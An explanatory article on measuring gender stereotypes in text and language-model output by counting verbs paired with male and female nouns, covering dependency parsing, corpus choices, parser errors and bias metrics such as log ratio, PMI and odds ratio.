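# Measuring gender stereotypes in text and language models by counting which verbs go with male and female nouns

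## What the method measures and where it comes from

Counting verbs by gender measures how a body of text describes men and women. A researcher collects every sentence in which a man or a woman does something, notes the verb, and identifies which verbs appear more with one gender than the other. The researcher then does the same for sentences in which somebody does something to a man or a woman. Each round produces two ranked lists, one of verbs associated more with women and one of verbs associated more with men.

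Linguists have made comparisons of this kind since at least the 1980s. The ranking by "largest deviation" comes from *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019), which used it on adjectives and verbs in 11 billion words of English books. Later researchers applied the same tools to text that language models write.

### The basic terms

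A gendered noun is a noun or pronoun that readers understand as referring to someone male or female, such as "king", "aunt" or "she". Grammatical gender, which makes the French word for "table" feminine, is irrelevant. Some words are hard to classify. Lancaster University's *Corpora and Sociolinguistics* cites a warning from Holmes (1994) that "man" can mean one male person or all humankind, and that it is hard to tell which is meant in "we need the right man for the job".

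A dependency parse is an automatic analysis that links each word of a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on and labels the link. In "the girl laughed", the parser links "girl" to "laughed" with the label nsubj, for nominal subject. In "they praised the king", it links "king" to "praised" with the label dobj, for direct object (newer labelling schemes write obj). "Girl" and "laugh" are counted as a subject pair, and "king" and "praise" as an object pair. Parsing is more reliable than taking the noun nearest the verb, which is often the wrong one. *BiasFinder* (2021), a paper on testing sentiment-analysis software for bias, includes the sentence "That guy from Blade Runner also cops a good billing", where the subject is "guy" although "Blade Runner" is closer to the verb.

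A lemma is the dictionary form of a word. Counting by lemma gives each verb a single total across its tenses, so "laughed" and "laughs" both count as "laugh". Hoyle and colleagues treated nouns the same way, reducing "stewardesses" to "steward" plus a tag for female and a tag for plural.

The baseline is the rate at which a verb would appear with a gender if gender made no difference. The deviation is how far the verb's actual rate with that gender is from the baseline, usually on a logarithmic scale. Raw counts can't be compared directly between genders because books mention men more often than women. In the corpus (collection of text) that Hoyle and colleagues used, male nouns occur 62.7 million times and female nouns 30.2 million times.

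Suppose a text has 2,000 sentences with a male subject and 1,000 with a female subject, and "laugh" occurs 30 times with each. Its rate is then 1.5 per cent with male subjects and 3 per cent with female subjects. The baseline is 60 occurrences in 3,000 sentences, or 2 per cent, so "laugh" occurs at 1.5 times its baseline rate with female subjects and 0.75 times with male subjects. Hoyle and colleagues give "Baltimorean" as an example of a word that should stay close to its baseline, because after adjusting for how common the two nouns are, there is no reason to expect it more often with "man" than with "woman".

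### The steps in order

1. Choose the gendered nouns. Hoyle and colleagues took 22 pairs, from "man" and "woman" to "wizard" and "witch", with their plurals, and added "he" and "she".
2. Parse the text. They relied on an existing resource by Goldberg and Orwant (2013), who had run a parser over 3.5 million digitised books.
3. Count each verb with each gendered noun, by lemma, keeping subjects and objects apart. This gave roughly 41 million subject pairs and 14 million object pairs.
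4. Compare the counts with a baseline, to allow for how common each verb and each gender is.
5. Rank the verbs by their deviation. Hoyle and colleagues did so with a statistical model that also sorts verbs into positive, negative and neutral uses.
6. Cut the ranking off somewhere. They printed the top 25 verbs in each list and ran their significance tests on the top 200.
7. Interpret what remains, by reading the list, by sorting its verbs into classes of meaning such as body or motion, or by checking it against what people believe about men and women.

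Every step involves a choice, and early choices limit what later steps can find. For instance, if "grandmother" is not among the chosen nouns, a verb that goes mostly with it can enter the female list only through its use with other female nouns.

### Forerunners in corpus linguistics

Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, began with single words and their collocates, the words that regularly appear with them, as "pretty" does with "girl". In an early study summarised by Lancaster University, Kjellmer (1986) found that men and women had similar ratios of subjects to objects in one corpus of American English and one of British English. Kjellmer had expected "woman" to be the object of a verb more often than "man", and the subject less often.

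Gesuato (2003), in *The company women and men keep*, read samples by hand instead. Gesuato drew random sets of 100 lines from the Cobuild corpus containing phrases such as "woman who" and "men who", and judged whether the person was acting or undergoing something. The women experienced an event or were on the receiving end of it in 157 of the 200 lines about women, and the men took an active part in 97 of the 200 lines about men. This need not contradict Kjellmer, who counted grammatical roles, while Gesuato judged meaning. In "woman who is afraid of flying", for example, the verb has a grammatical subject but nobody is doing anything. Subject pairs also record grammar, since the label nsubj marks a position in the sentence that the doer of an action often fills, but not always.

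Later studies used larger corpora and better software. Pearce (2008), in *Investigating the Collocational Behaviour of MAN and WOMAN in the BNC*, used the 100-million-word British National Corpus. According to Jevrić (2017), in *‘Medical Men’ and ‘Mad Women’*, Pearce concluded that the collocates of "man" suggest competitiveness, rationality, aggression and dominance, while those of "woman" suggest emotional intemperance, physical weakness and subordination. Moon (2014), in *From gorgeous to grumpy*, studied the adjectives that accompany men and women of different ages in the 450-million-word Bank of English. Norberg (2016) examined how writers portray boys and girls in another corpus of 100 million words.

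Lists of frequent collocates can mislead. Jevrić listed the hundred most frequent adjectives before "man" and before "woman" in the British National Corpus. "Stupid woman" made the list with 18 occurrences. A direct search also found "stupid man" 18 times, but it was missing from the list for "man" because that list ended at "grey man", with 25 occurrences. Anyone comparing only the two lists would have concluded that writers call women stupid but not men.

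Hoyle and colleagues instead criticized the usual practice of taking one pair of nouns and reporting the top collocates of one word that it did not share with the other. This wastes data and limits the conclusion to that pair, since what holds for "boy" and "girl" may not hold for "uncle" and "aunt". They therefore pooled their 23 pairs and asked how the choice of verb depends on gender across all of them. With pooling, a verb that goes with kings could be mistaken for one that goes with men in general. Their statistical model reduces this risk by giving each noun pair a separate term, which can account for verbs that go with royalty of either sex. Their corpus was also about 24 times the size of Moon's.

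Earlier studies had used both pooling and parsing. Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011), in *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, searched a two-billion-word crawl of British websites for everyday actions such as "become nurse". For each occurrence, they found the nearest "he", "she" or personal name to the left, without parsing the sentence. They then compared the male share for each action with a baseline, the male share across all actions. Jockers and Kirilloff (2016) used a parser in *Understanding Gender and Character Agency in the 19th Century Novel*. According to *From a distance you might mistake her for a man*, by Kirilloff, Capuano and colleagues, Jockers and Kirilloff extracted pairs such as "he said" and "she walked" from novels and trained a classifier to predict the pronoun's gender from the verb alone.

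Stuhler (2024) also took up Kjellmer's question and reached a different answer. Stuhler analysed 87,531 works of fiction from 1850 to 2010 to find which character in a pair mainly acts on the other. In relationships between a man and a woman, the female character was more likely to be the passive one. The gap has narrowed since the nineteenth century but had not closed by the twenty-first. The answers may differ partly because Stuhler looked at pairs of characters, whereas total counts of subjects and objects do not show who acts on whom.

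### Text, model output and model probabilities

People use "gender bias" to mean at least three measurable things, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the others.

The original method measures only skew in existing text, such as a verb that goes with women at a higher rate than with men in a given corpus. Hoyle and colleagues were explicit about this because many of their contemporaries were studying word embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent each word based on the words that appear near it. One can rank adjectives by how closely their embeddings align with "she" or "he", but the ranking does not guarantee that anyone in the text used those adjectives to describe women or men. A count of parsed pairs guarantees that the words were used this way, apart from the parser's mistakes.

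The skew describes the people mentioned in a text, regardless of who wrote it. Herdağdelen and Baroni compared the skew in their web corpus with differences between male and female writers on Twitter. They took millions of English tweets, guessed each writer's gender from the first name, and scored each action by which gender mentioned it more. The two sets of scores barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.19 (1 would mean that both put the actions in the same order, and about 0 that the orders were unrelated). In the web corpus, for example, women "resolved issues" more often than men, but on Twitter men mentioned doing so more than women did.

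Skew in model output is a property of the text a language model writes when prompted. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compares lemma counts in persuasive text that Meta's Llama 3.3 wrote for women and for men. "Home" appeared 18 times in the text for women and 7 times in the text for men, while "empower" appeared 9 times for women and never for men. "Experience" appeared 35 times for women and 49 times for men, and "bro" appeared 7 times, only for men. These totals count a word wherever it appears, regardless of its subject or object. Counting verbs paired with their subjects or objects would require parsing the output like a corpus.

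A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and these probabilities can also lean towards one gender. They can be measured without having the model generate any text. *Implicit causality in GPT-2* (2022) is an early example, using a model that OpenAI released in 2019. Some verbs lead readers to expect an explanation about the subject ("Anna annoyed Paul because she ..."), and others about the object ("Anna admired Paul because he ..."). The paper tested whether GPT-2 gave a lower surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability) to "he" or to "she" at that point. Each pair of nouns appeared in both orders so that position favoured neither gender. The model's preferences followed the human pattern except when the subject was female and the verb pointed to the subject, where it did no better than chance.

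A language model's output depends on the probabilities it gives to words and on how the software picks from them. If a model gives "she" a probability of 60 per cent and "he" 40 per cent, software that always picks the most likely word will write "she" every time, while software that picks at random in proportion to the probabilities will write it about six times in ten.

Some researchers use models to study text, which makes it easy to lose the distinction between measuring text and measuring models. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender associations of about 100,000 words and phrases in 12 language models and treated the result as a pattern in online text. They found that verbs and adverbs have more male associations than nouns. In a separate test, they examined the words that people and models gave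 when asked for free associations. Using a model to study a culture requires assuming that the model reflects the text it learned from, whereas counting verbs in the text itself does not.

### Uneven association and stereotype

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a group are like or ought to do. Guilbeault and Desikan write that researchers have mostly studied gender stereotypes as "biased beliefs about people and social roles". A verb count records how often verbs appear with male and female nouns, and those frequencies can differ for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

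Hoyle and colleagues illustrate this with two adjectives. "Pregnant" almost always describes women, an imbalance they consider benign because women are the ones who bear children. They contrast it with "brilliant", which a study of teaching evaluations by Storage and colleagues (2016) found was used less often for female professors than for male ones. Hoyle and colleagues think stereotypes likely explain that difference. The size of an imbalance doesn't show whether it reflects a stereotype. A ranking by deviation would probably put "pregnant" far above "brilliant", since biology makes the association between "pregnant" and women nearly total.

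Verbs can also be associated with one gender without reflecting a stereotype. In Herdağdelen and Baroni's web corpus, the ten most feminine actions included "give birth" and "become pregnant", but also "take part" and "provide information", which fit no obvious stereotype. The ten most masculine included "become king", and "king" is by definition a man's title.

Finding out which imbalances match a stereotype requires evidence of people's beliefs that doesn't come from the counts. Herdağdelen and Baroni asked 112 people to rate actions on a five-point scale from typically feminine to typically masculine, and "become nurse" and "catch football" came out at opposite ends. Across the 433 rated actions that the web corpus covered, the rank correlation between the ratings and the corpus scores was 0.27, so an action's gender lean in text only weakly predicted how people rated it. The correlation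 rose to 0.47 for the roughly half of the actions that leaned the same way in the web corpus and on Twitter. They did not attribute the remaining disagreement to error alone. In their view, the ratings reflect what people consider typical, the web pages what writers report men and women doing, and the tweets what men and women like to talk about.

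## Turning sentences into counts of verbs by gender

In the sentence "The princesses thanked the old king", a parser treats "thanked" as the main word, links "princesses" to it as its subject (nsubj) and "king" as its direct object (dobj), and attaches "old" to "king". Counting then takes four steps.

1. Look for words on the list of gendered nouns. Here these are "princesses" and "king".
2. Follow the link from each noun to its verb and read the label. Both links lead to "thanked", one as subject and one as object.
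3. Reduce the words to lemmas. "Thanked" becomes "thank". In the scheme that Hoyle and colleagues used, "princesses" becomes "prince" plus a tag for female and a tag for plural.
4. Add one to the cell for "thank" and "princesses" in the table of subject pairs, and one to the cell for "thank" and "king" in the table of object pairs.

A parser can analyse a sentence's grammar without the meanings of most of its words. In *Syntactic Ngrams over Time*, Goldberg (2013) gives the invented example "the krumpets gnorked the koof with a shlap", which Google's parser analysed correctly. The word order and the endings show that krumpets did something to a koof.

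### The parsed books

Hoyle and colleagues took their counts from a dataset that Goldberg and Orwant (2013) describe in *A Dataset of Syntactic-Ngrams over Time*. The dataset covers 3,473,595 scanned English books published between 1520 and 2008. Most of the text dates from after 1800. It contains counts of sentence fragments rather than whole parsed sentences. One entry might give the number of times "king" was the object of "thanked" in each year. Hoyle and colleagues added the years together, so uses of a verb in 1650 and in 2000 go into the same count.

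Goldberg and Orwant put the size of the corpus at 345 billion words, but Hoyle and colleagues put it at 11 billion. The dataset has just over 10 billion distinct fragments, so Hoyle and colleagues may have mistaken the number of fragments for the number of words.

Goldberg and Orwant also skipped sentences of more than 60 words and pages with more than 600 blank spaces, which usually meant a bad scan. They then dropped every fragment that occurred fewer than ten times in the whole corpus. This threshold applies to word forms rather than lemmas, so if "policewoman" was the subject of "laughed" nine times and of "laughs" nine times, both entries disappear and the pair's total is zero instead of 18. Rare nouns lose the most this way, and since the books mention women less often than men, pairs with female nouns probably lose more than pairs with male nouns.

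### What the noun list decides

The list has 23 rows, but a few words account for most of the occurrences. "Man" makes up 64 per cent of the male occurrences (39.9 million of 62.7 million), and "woman" makes up 38 per cent of the female ones (11.5 million of 30.2 million). The rarer female words, from "queen" to "stewardess", together occur only 2.2 million times.

Kinship words make up much of the difference. "Father", "husband" and "son" together occur 8.9 million times, as do "mother", "wife" and "daughter", but they make up 14 per cent of the male total and 29 per cent of the female total. In a plain comparison of totals, verbs of family life would therefore have about twice as much weight for women. Hoyle and colleagues' model has a separate term for each noun pair, which can correct for this where both nouns occur with the same verbs, as "husband" and "wife" do with "marry".

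The term can't correct for a verb that suits only one member of a pair. "Burn" and "fertilize" are both among the 25 highest-ranked verbs with women as object. "Burn" plausibly comes from accounts of witch trials, since "witch" is on the list and writers seldom describe anyone burning a wizard. "Fertilize" may come partly from books on beekeeping, where "queen" means a bee. Similarly, "praise", "thank", "exalt" and "glorify" rank high with men as object, perhaps because "god" and "lord" are on the male side of the list. These explanations are guesses from the printed tables, but they show how a single noun could put a verb on a list that is supposed to describe men or women in general.

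The list gives the plural of "hero" as "heros", so a program that used the list as printed would miss "heroes". It also includes "he" and "she" but not "him" and "her", so "They praised her" would produce no object pair unless the lemmatizer (the software that finds dictionary forms) had already turned "her" into "she".

The list of nouns has no personal names, so "Elizabeth laughed" is not counted, even though novels usually call their main characters by name. Each noun has to be either male or female, so there is no category for non-binary people or for anyone a writer calls "they".

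### Counting only pronouns, or using names

In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) used a much shorter list of gendered words, just "he" and "she". They studied 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction from the website Wattpad and counted only verbs with one of these pronouns as the subject. From "she ruined him utterly", they extracted "she" and "ruin" and ignored "him". This gave them 42 million pairs, 25 million male and 17 million female, which they used to show, among other things, that male characters act more violently. Pronouns are frequent and avoid the problems with titles and kinship words. But because the study left out objects, its counts don't measure what other characters do to women or men.

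The pronouns "he" and "she" seem to have contributed little or nothing to the published book counts, even though they are on Hoyle and colleagues' list. Fast and colleagues found 42 million pairs with those two pronouns alone. Hoyle and colleagues report slightly fewer subject pairs, 41 million, from a corpus at least six times as large and with 22 pairs of nouns in addition to the pronouns. Fiction's heavier use of pronouns is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. "He" and "she" are also missing from Hoyle and colleagues' table of noun frequencies, where the catch-all row for other male words has only 6.8 million occurrences. Hoyle and colleagues do not explain the figures.

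Herdağdelen and Baroni (in a manuscript dated February 2011 but not posted to a preprint server until 2025) assigned each action to the nearest pronoun or name on its left, which requires no parser. In their example "Jack tried to solve the problem", this rule links Jack to "solve", whereas a strict subject link would connect him only with "tried". The rule fails on sentences such as "Jack, who adored Mary, solved the problem", because Mary is nearer to "solved". They also allowed one extra word between the words of a phrase, which produces false matches, such as counting "longing for holiday" as an occurrence of "long holiday".

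Names also require a guess about gender. Herdağdelen and Baroni applied lists of popular American names to British websites as well as to Twitter. Pronouns mark gender directly, but not always reliably. Phrases with "do", such as "do so", came out strongly masculine in the web corpus, and they suspected this was because writers had often used "he" for people in general.

Neither the parser nor the nearest-word rule identifies whom a pronoun refers to. This is a minor problem when counting verbs by gender, because "she" indicates a female whoever it refers to, but it is a serious one when studying a particular character. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) needed the gender of each main character in stories that language models wrote about people in 106 occupations. The researchers used names to determine it, because a "he" or "she" might refer to somebody else in the story, and some stories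 were in the first person, with no such pronoun for the narrator.

### Sentences that fall through the net

Goldberg and Orwant used a labelling scheme called basic Stanford dependencies, which gives each word exactly one link to the word it depends on, so the words for many people who take part in an action have no direct link to its verb. The table below shows what a program counts if it accepts only the labels nsubj and dobj. Hoyle and colleagues name these two labels and describe no further rules.

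| Sentence | What the program counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| They murdered the king. | "king" as object of "murder" | nothing |
| The king was murdered. | nothing | "king" as the victim |
| She laughed and danced. | "she" as subject of "laugh" | "she" as subject of "dance" |
| The king and queen fled. | "king" as subject of "flee" | "queen" as subject of "flee" |
| The woman who sang left. | "woman" as subject of "leave" | "woman" as subject of "sing" |
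| She did not laugh. | "she" as subject of "laugh" | the "not" |
| She was made to leave. | nothing | "she" as the person forced, and as the one who leaves |

The passive is the most important omission for a study of how writers treat men and women. In "the king was murdered", the king is the grammatical subject, but somebody else is acting on him. Parsers, including the more recent spaCy, label such subjects nsubjpass instead of nsubj. A program that ignores nsubjpass misses a common way of writing about victims, and one that treats it as an ordinary subject counts the king as the murderer. Moving passive subjects into the object table would fix both problems.

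Coordination may also affect the genders unequally. In "the king and queen fled", the scheme links only the first noun to the verb and attaches the second noun to the first. Phrases such as "king and queen" and "husband and wife" usually put the man first, so the count misses the woman, though "mother" often comes before "father". The count also misses relative clauses, because the subject of "sang" in "the woman who sang" is "who". Gesuato's hand-read samples consisted of such phrases, "woman who" and "men who", so the two methods cover partly different sentences.

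The plain word pairs also leave out "not" and auxiliary verbs such as "have", because Goldberg and Orwant treat them as markers that add detail to a verb. "He killed", "he did not kill" and "he might have killed" therefore all count as "kill". The dataset has an extended version that keeps these markers, and larger fragments that cover some relative clauses and coordinated phrases. A researcher could use these to recover many of the missing pairs.

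### Errors in the published lists

Some entries in the verb lists that Hoyle and colleagues printed are clearly not what they seem.

"Compassionate" appears among the verbs with women as subject, and "gentle" among those with men as object. Both can be verbs, as in "to gentle a horse" or, in older books, "to compassionate" (pity) someone, but they are far more common as adjectives, so the software probably mistook many adjectives for verbs. It may have made the same mistake with "incarnate", which ranks high with men as subject and could come from "God incarnate". "Gi", which appears in the subject lists for both men and women, isn't a standard English verb. It might come from a dialect spelling of "give" or from a scanning error.

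Other errors come from the lemmatizer. "Fall" and "fell" appear separately in the list of verbs with women as subject, as do "see" and "saw" in the list with women as object. The lemmatizer may have left "fell" and "saw" unchanged because they are also dictionary forms, as in felling a tree and sawing wood. The same ambiguity could matter more for "bore", which ranks among the negative verbs with men as object, because some of its counts could come from sentences such as "she bore a son". "Favor" and "favour" also take up two of the 25 positions in a list with men as subject, although they are American and British spellings of the same verb.

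The strangest entry is "exclaim" with women as object, since "exclaim" doesn't take a person as its object. The parser probably mistook subjects for objects where novels report speech, as in "'Never!' exclaimed the lady", because the subject follows the verb. "Cry", "scream" and "weep" also rank high with women as object, possibly for the same reason. Hoyle and colleagues do not discuss these entries, so this explanation is an inference from the lists. *Parsing Early Modern English for Linguistic Search* (2020) gives it some indirect support, reporting that missed subjects after the verb, as in "thynke you", were among the main errors of a parser on historical English.

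If the inference is right, the error records a woman who speaks as a woman to whom somebody does something. The dataset doesn't include the sentences themselves, but Goldberg and Orwant also published each verb together with everything directly attached to it. A researcher could look up "exclaimed" with "lady" as its object and check how often the verb has a subject. If it seldom has one, the lady is almost certainly the speaker.

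### How accurate the parsers are

Goldberg and Orwant declined to publish an accuracy figure because their books vary so much in genre, period and scan quality that they thought any single number would mislead. They believed most of the output was correct but expected "a fair share of annotation errors". They had trained the parser on the *Wall Street Journal*, the Brown corpus of twentieth-century American English and a collection of questions, none of which resembles an eighteenth-century novel.

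More recent parsers do very well on subjects and objects in modern text. For each label, Explosion, the company behind spaCy, publishes a score that combines the share of the parser's links that are right with the share of true links it finds. Version 3.7.3 of one of its English models scores 98.0 per cent on nsubj and 97.2 on dobj, but 95.6 on passive subjects, 89.3 on coordination and 88.9 on relative clauses. Recovering the missing pairs in the table above would therefore mean relying on links the parser gets wrong more often.

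About 2 per cent of the subject links that the model proposes are wrong, which would mean some 800,000 mistakes in 41 million pairs. Errors spread evenly across all verbs and both genders would do little harm, since they would mostly blur real differences. Errors that recur in one kind of sentence do more damage because they affect the same few verbs repeatedly, as seems to have happened with "exclaim".

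Such errors are most likely when the text differs from the parser's training data. *CAIT* (2026) compared Stanza, a common general-purpose parser, with one trained on conversations between children and adults. Stanza made systematic errors on such conversations, probably because it was trained on standard written text, and the specialised parser avoided these errors.

Parsers might also work better on men's writing than on women's. Garimella and colleagues (2019) reported that a parser trained on men's sentences did best on men's sentences, while women's sentences benefited from mixed training data. Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, repeated the experiments and could not reproduce this result. They used the same English newspaper sentences, added German ones and a second type of parser, and trained each model six times to see how much the results varied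 by chance. On the English data, the parser trained on women's sentences did best on women's sentences, and the one with mixed training did best on men's. Few of the differences were statistically significant.

Women's sentences were, however, consistently easier to parse. Go and Falenska traced this to how the original study had balanced its data. There were fewer sentences by women, so Garimella and colleagues matched each one with a man's sentence of similar length, accepting a looser match when no close one was left. In the English data, men's sentences were on average 0.24 words shorter than women's before the matching and 3.19 words longer after it, and parsers make more mistakes in longer sentences.

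This result concerns the gender of the writer, whereas a verb count depends on the gender of the people in the sentence. A parser could be equally accurate for male and female writers and still make more errors about women, for instance if novelists wrote "exclaimed the lady" more often than "exclaimed the man". The finding about length also matters for verb counts, because the error rates for men and women will probably differ if a corpus mentions men in longer sentences.

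### Grammatical links against word windows

An alternative to parsing is to count every verb within a fixed distance of a gendered noun, such as five words on either side. This needs almost no software and avoids parsing errors. It also catches most of the verbs that strict grammatical links miss. In "the king was murdered", "murdered" is two words from "king", and in "she laughed and danced", both verbs are within three words of "she".

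However, a window doesn't show who did what. In Fast and colleagues' example, "she ruined him utterly", the verb is next to both pronouns, so a window would give "ruin" one female and one male count. Using grammatical links, the woman is counted as the subject and the man as the object, if "him" is on the list. Like the nearest-word rule, windows also pick up verbs that go with someone else.

A link can connect a noun and a verb at any distance, but parsers are less reliable when the two are far apart. *Scaling Graph-Based Dependency Parsing with Arc Vectorization and Attention-Based Refinement* (2025) found that long links were difficult for every parser it tested, in both English and French. Most of the errors still involved words one to five places apart, because most links are that short. Links are the better choice for studying what people do and what others do to them, because a window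 can't separate subjects from objects. A window count is still useful as a check. If a verb is strongly associated with women as its object when counted by link, but only weakly associated with women when the same text is counted by window, that is a reason to read the sentences it appears in.

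## Choosing a baseline and computing the deviation

Counting gives each verb two numbers, one for women and one for men. To rank the verbs, a researcher also needs a baseline to compare those numbers with. For example, an invented text might contain 100,000 subject pairs for women and 200,000 for men, with "giggle" as the verb in 60 of the women's pairs and 20 of the men's. The usual scores are all computed from a two-by-two table of these counts, with women and men as the rows and "giggle" and all other verbs as the columns.

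| | "giggle" | other verbs | all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | a = 60 | b = 99,940 | 100,000 |
| men | c = 20 | d = 199,980 | 200,000 |

The same text also has "strut", with 3 female subjects and 1 male, and "say", with 5,000 female subjects and 11,000 male.

### Rates and the log ratio

A verb's rate with a gender is its count divided by all of that gender's pairs, which is a/(a + b) for women and c/(c + d) for men. "Giggle" makes up 60 of every 100,000 pairs with women and 10 of every 100,000 with men, so its rate is six times as high with women. The log ratio is the logarithm of that number:

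log ratio = ln [ a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) ] = ln 6 = 1.79

Taking the logarithm makes the score symmetric between genders. A verb with a rate six times as high for men scores −1.79, one with a rate six times as high for women scores 1.79, and one with equal rates scores zero. These scores use the natural logarithm, but some researchers use base 2, which turns 1.79 into 2.58, so scores from different papers may need converting.

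"Strut" also scores 1.79, because its rates per 100,000 pairs are 3 for women and 0.5 for men, but four occurrences are much weaker evidence than 80. "Say" scores −0.10 because its rates are close, at 5.5 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women. It occurs more than twice as often with men, but men also have twice as many pairs.

Subtracting the rates instead of dividing them would give a very different ranking. Per 100,000 pairs, the gap is 50 for "giggle", 2.5 for "strut" and 500 for "say", which leans towards men. "Say" would then have by far the largest deviation, although it has the smallest log ratio.

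*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern in the labels that software had given to a large collection of photographs. When the researchers subtracted rates, the 15 labels most skewed towards "woman" were almost all common ones, such as "Happiness" and "Fashion", which the software had applied to more than 100,000 images each. Dividing the rates gave mostly rare labels, such as "Treggings" and "Boho-chic". For verbs, subtraction likewise favours everyday words and division favours unusual ones. Research on stereotypes mostly uses division, which finds the verbs most particular to one gender, but a reader of the invented text would meet the imbalance in "say" far more often than the one in "strut".

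### Pointwise mutual information

The log ratio compares women with men, while pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares each gender with the pooled text (the female and male pairs together). Church and Hanks proposed PMI in 1990, in *Word Association Norms Mutual Information and Lexicography*, as a way to estimate from text how strongly people associate words such as "doctor" and "nurse". The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* defines it as comparing how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent.

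"Giggle" occurs 80 times in the pooled text, and a third of all pairs have a female subject. If gender made no difference, about 26.7 of the 80 would have a female subject. The actual number is 60, which is 2.25 times as many, so the PMI is ln 2.25, or 0.81. For male subjects, the expected number is 53.3 and the actual number is 20, so the PMI is ln 0.375, or −0.98.

With N for the total number of pairs, here 300,000, the definition is:

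PMI with women = ln [ a/N ÷ ( (a + c)/N × (a + b)/N ) ]

Cancelling one N and rearranging gives:

PMI with women = ln [ a/(a + b) ÷ (a + c)/N ]

This is the verb's rate with women divided by its rate in the pooled text. PMI with men is the same expression with c/(c + d) in place of a/(a + b). Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, subtract one from the other. Both contain the pooled rate, so it drops out:

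PMI with women − PMI with men = ln [ a/(a + b) ÷ c/(c + d) ] = log ratio

For "giggle", the difference is 0.81 − (−0.98) = 1.79. Aka and colleagues derive the same identity for their image labels. This identity makes a difference between two PMI values easy to interpret. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021), an updated version of the first paper, reports a difference of 1.32 for "nurse" in the English Wikipedia, which means that "nurse" is about 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words such as "she" and "daughter" as near male ones.

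Estimating negative PMI values takes more text than estimating positive ones. In the textbook appendix's example, two words each make up one word in a million, so by chance they would occur together about once in a trillion. Only an enormous corpus could show that they occur together less often than that. Gender is an easier case because each gender has a large share of the pairs, but the PMI of −0.98 for "strut" with men is still based on only one occurrence, compared with 2.7 expected by chance.

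Aka and colleagues recommend a normalised form of PMI that gives more weight to common words. One version divides the PMI of a verb and a gender by minus the logarithm of their share of all pairs. The difference between women and men is then 0.20 for "giggle" and 0.15 for "strut", so the two verbs no longer tie. However, these differences no longer convert directly into a ratio such as "six times as often".

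### The odds ratio

The odds of a verb are its count divided by the count of all other verbs, rather than by the count of all verbs. The odds ratio divides the odds for women by the odds for men:

odds ratio = (a/b) ÷ (c/d)

When a verb is rare, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of the rates, because leaving the verb out of the total hardly changes the total. The logarithm of the odds ratio then nearly equals the log ratio. Valentini and colleagues give the condition as b much larger than a, and d much larger than c. In the table for "giggle", b is 99,940 and a + b is 100,000. The odds ratio is 6.003, and the ratio of the rates is exactly 6.

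| | "giggle" | "strut" | "say" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate with women | 0.06% | 0.003% | 5% |
| Rate with men | 0.01% | 0.0005% | 5.5% |
| Log ratio | 1.792 | 1.792 | −0.095 |
| Log of the odds ratio | 1.792 | 1.792 | −0.101 |
| PMI with women | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.06 |
| PMI with men | −0.98 | −0.98 | 0.03 |

The approximation is slightly worse for "say", which makes up about one pair in 20, and it fails for the most common verbs. If "be" made up 30 per cent of the pairs with women and 20 per cent of those with men, the ratio of the rates would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 1.71. For nearly all other verbs, choosing one ratio over the other makes no practical difference. Valentini and colleagues use the odds ratio because there is a simple formula for its margin of error.

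A count of zero breaks both ratios. Without its one male subject, "strut" would have a log ratio of infinity. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* avoids this by adding a small number to every count, but the score depends heavily on the number chosen. If the totals stay as they are, adding 0.5 would give "strut" a log ratio of 2.64, and adding 0.1 would give it 4.13.

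### Why PMI scores are higher for the rarer gender

The formula for PMI can also be written with the verb's own total as the starting point:

PMI with women = ln [ a/(a + c) ÷ (a + b)/N ]

PMI for women is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their share of the verb's pairs to their share of all pairs. A share can't exceed 1, so PMI can't exceed minus the logarithm of the gender's share of all pairs. In the invented text, women have a third of the pairs and men have two thirds, so the maximum PMI is −ln(1/3), or 1.10, for women and −ln(2/3), or 0.41, for men.

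A verb that occurs only with men therefore scores 0.41 with men, the highest score possible for them. A verb that occurs 50 times with women and 50 times with men gets the same score with women, because a half divided by a third is 1.5, and ln 1.5 is 0.41. A researcher who listed every verb with a PMI above 0.5 would find none for men, whatever the text contained. The average PMI of the top 25 verbs would also tend to be higher for women, which could look like evidence that writers stereotype women more.

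The log ratio and PMI rank the verbs within each list in the same order. With only two genders in the pool, a verb with a higher log ratio always has a higher PMI with women and a lower PMI with men, so the top 25 verbs for each gender are the same by either score. The log ratio is better for comparing the two lists because it gives equal differences in rate scores of equal size. A verb whose rate is six times as high with women scores 1.79, and one whose rate is six times as high with men scores −1.79. PMI gives the first verb 0.81 with women and the second 0.33 with men.

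### What the scores leave out

Each score adjusts for how many pairs each gender has, so it doesn't show how often the text mentions women and men. If an editor randomly deleted nine of every ten sentences about women, "giggle" would occur with female nouns 6 times in 10,000 pairs instead of 60 times in 100,000. Its log ratio would still be 1.79, and the log ratio for "say" would still be −0.10. A text with almost no women in it can therefore have the same largest-deviation lists as one that is half about women.

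PMI against the pooled text does change after the deletion. The PMI of "giggle" with women rises from 0.81 to 1.58, because the pooled text is now almost entirely about men. This misleadingly makes it look as if writers associate giggling with women more strongly than before, although the remaining sentences are unchanged. PMI values from two corpora are therefore not comparable if the share of text about women differs between them.

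In the books that Hoyle and colleagues studied, male nouns outnumber female ones by 62.7 million to 30.2 million. If the verb pairs divide in the same proportion, a verb with zero deviation appears about 2.1 times as often with men as with women. Hoyle and colleagues mention the imbalance in a footnote and adjust for it, which makes sense because they are comparing how writers describe men and women. But the imbalance may matter to readers at least as much as the fact that writers use "giggle" mostly for women.

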